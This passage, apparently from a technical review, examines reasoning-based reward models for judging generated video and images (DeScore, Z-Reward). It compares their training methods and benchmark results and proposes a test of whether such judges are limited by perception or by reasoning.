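In the first stage, Qwen3-VL-8B writes rationales for 22,000 human-labelled pairs of videos, and a filter keeps the rationales that imply the preferred video. The whole model then trains with the Bradley-Terry loss. In a random share of the examples, the developers delete the rationale, so the head has to score from the video and prompt alone. This keeps the head from relying entirely on the rationale, which can misdescribe the video.

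The second stage has two objectives:

L = L_GRPO + 0.005 × L_BT

L_GRPO trains only the rationale. Its reward depends on the format, the length, and the share of partial scores for subject, motion, camera, setting and style that match the labels. If four of the five match, that part of the reward is 0.8. L_BT is the Bradley-Terry loss on the head's scores after eight freshly sampled rationales per video, so the head keeps learning from the model's current rationales, and its gradient gives the direction in which to change each score.

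Wang and colleagues say their length reward discourages excessive length, but the printed formula gives the maximum reward to any rationale of 2,000 tokens or more. By their own argument, this makes the GRPO updates noisier.

All the versions in the next table start from Qwen3-VL-8B. The figures leave out ties.

| Version | DeScore's own test set | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
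| Scalar, no rationale | 58.8% | 58.5% | 58.9% |
| First stage, without masking | 61.5% | 63.6% | 65.4% |
| First stage, with masking | 65.6% | 68.5% | 67.2% |
| Reasoning and verdict in one text | 68.3% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| Both stages, but no L_BT in the second | 69.1% | 75.4% | 64.8% |
| DeScore | 73.4% | 76.5% | 76.8% |

Comparing the first two rows gives the fairest estimate of what a rationale adds, which is 2.7 to 6.5 points. Masking adds another 1.8 to 4.9 points. Comparing the scalar version with the finished DeScore would exaggerate the benefit of reasoning, because the scalar version had no second stage. The version that put its reasoning and verdict in one text scored 5 to 7 points lower than DeScore despite using additional data, though it also compared two videos at a time instead of scoring each alone. Leaving out L_BT lowered the VideoGen-RewardBench score by 12 points, so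 better rationales are of little use if the head does not adapt to them.

The comparison with released models needs more care:

| Model | Kind | DeScore's own test set | GenAI-Bench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoAlign | Scalar | 64.2% | 72.8% | 72.2% |
| VisionReward | Generative, no rationale | 57.1% | 72.4% | 61.1% |
| UnifiedReward-Think | Reasoning | 57.8% | 70.9% | 58.2% |
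| VideoScore2 | Reasoning | 61.7% | 61.6% | 49.7% |
| DeScore | Rationale, then numerical head | 73.4% | 76.5% | 76.8% |

The labels on VideoGen-RewardBench record which video follows the prompt better. VideoAlign and VideoScore2 have a separate score for this, but for VisionReward and UnifiedReward-Think the test used overall verdicts, which also reflect visual quality. In the MSRL comparison, UnifiedReward-Think scored 80.5% on that benchmark and 82.3% on GenAI-Bench, so its low figures here are probably largely due to the test set-up. DeScore's leads of 3.7 and 4.6 points over VideoAlign are more reliable. When ties were allowed, UnifiedReward-Think scored 54.8% on GenAI-Bench, ahead of DeScore's 50.4%.

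DeScore judges only whether a video matches its prompt, so it may miss implausible motion and visual artifacts, as its developers acknowledge. It also sees only two frames per second, or about ten frames of a five-second clip, and reasoning cannot reveal a flicker that falls between them.

Training a small video generator with a version of GRPO, using DeScore as the reward, raised its aesthetic score from 0.547 to 0.645. The test didn't include any other reward model, so it doesn't show that reasoning was necessary for this gain.

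### Distilling a visual judge

Reasoning can also help when judging still images. *RationalRewards* (2026) reports that an 8B reasoning reward model beat every open scalar model it was compared with on three benchmarks of generated and edited images. But image generators need a great many judgments, so writing out the reasoning for each one takes a lot of compute.

*Z-Reward* (Jin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trains a 27B judge to reason before scoring, then teaches a 9B model to give the same scores without writing anything first. Annotators rated images from 1 to 5, in half-point steps, for prompt alignment, realism, aesthetics and physical plausibility. The 27B judge writes its reasoning and assigns a probability to each possible score. Its final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by these probabilities.

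GRPO rewards the teacher for getting the gap between two images right and for keeping its score μ close to the human score ŝ, using 1 − |μ − ŝ|/4 for closeness. Two further losses train the scores and gaps directly. If people rated two images 4.5 and 3.5, the gap loss penalises a predicted gap of 2 as much as a gap of 0, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss would be lower for the wider gap. The 9B student then learns to match the teacher's whole distribution over scores, so it also learns which other scores the teacher gave substantial probability. It generates one token per score, while the 9B models that reason generate about 750.

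The table shows how often each model ordered two images as people did.

| Training | Reasons before scoring | 27B | 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | No | 74.4% | 65.6% |
| Imitation of human scores | No | 81.4% | 74.6% |
| GRPO | Yes | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| GRPO with direct losses | Yes | 89.6% | 84.0% |
| Distillation from the 27B teacher | No | – | 88.6% |

The student scores within a point of its teacher and beats the 9B model that does its own reasoning by 4.7 points. Training a 9B model to reproduce the teacher's style of reasoning gave only 83.1%. For a developer who can run a large judge once, distilling its scores looks clearly better than making a small judge reason about every image.

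It is less certain how much the teacher's reasoning helps the student. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the direct losses sometimes leave the score only weakly connected to the reasoning, and they don't test a student trained on the scores of a 27B judge that doesn't reason. They also use their own test set. Most of the remaining errors are on pairs with similar human scores, since the teacher was right 98.9% of the time and the student 98.0% when those scores differed by more than half a point.

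Because the student model's score changes smoothly with the image, the developers could use its gradient to train an image generator directly. In a blind comparison on 400 prompts, the share of the trained generator's images that people rated better than the original generator's was 41.3 percentage points higher than the share they rated worse.

### Finding out whether perception or reasoning is the limit

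Judges seem to be limited by different things in different tasks. MSRL's gains from text-only training suggest that judges of visual answers often lacked skill at comparing responses, and DeScore's first stage suggests that checking a prompt point by point helps with video. Perception is the more likely limit for short answers about one detail, and for image judges like HPSv3 that lost visual skills in training. These explanations are partly guesses, because none of the experiments varied what the judge could see while keeping its reasoning fixed.

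A developer can test this on a few hundred labelled pairs. For each pair, someone writes an accurate description of the relevant visible facts, without mentioning either response or which is better. The judge then evaluates each pair with and without the description. For generated images, each image needs its own description.

If the judge's accuracy rises sharply when it is given the descriptions, it was misreading the visuals, and a stronger vision model, higher resolution or more frames should help more than longer rationales. If accuracy barely changes, the judge probably picked up enough visual information but weighed it badly, and more preference data, including text-only pairs, is the better fix. Aesthetic judgments are harder to test this way because a description that accurately conveys an image's appeal would already include much of the verdict.
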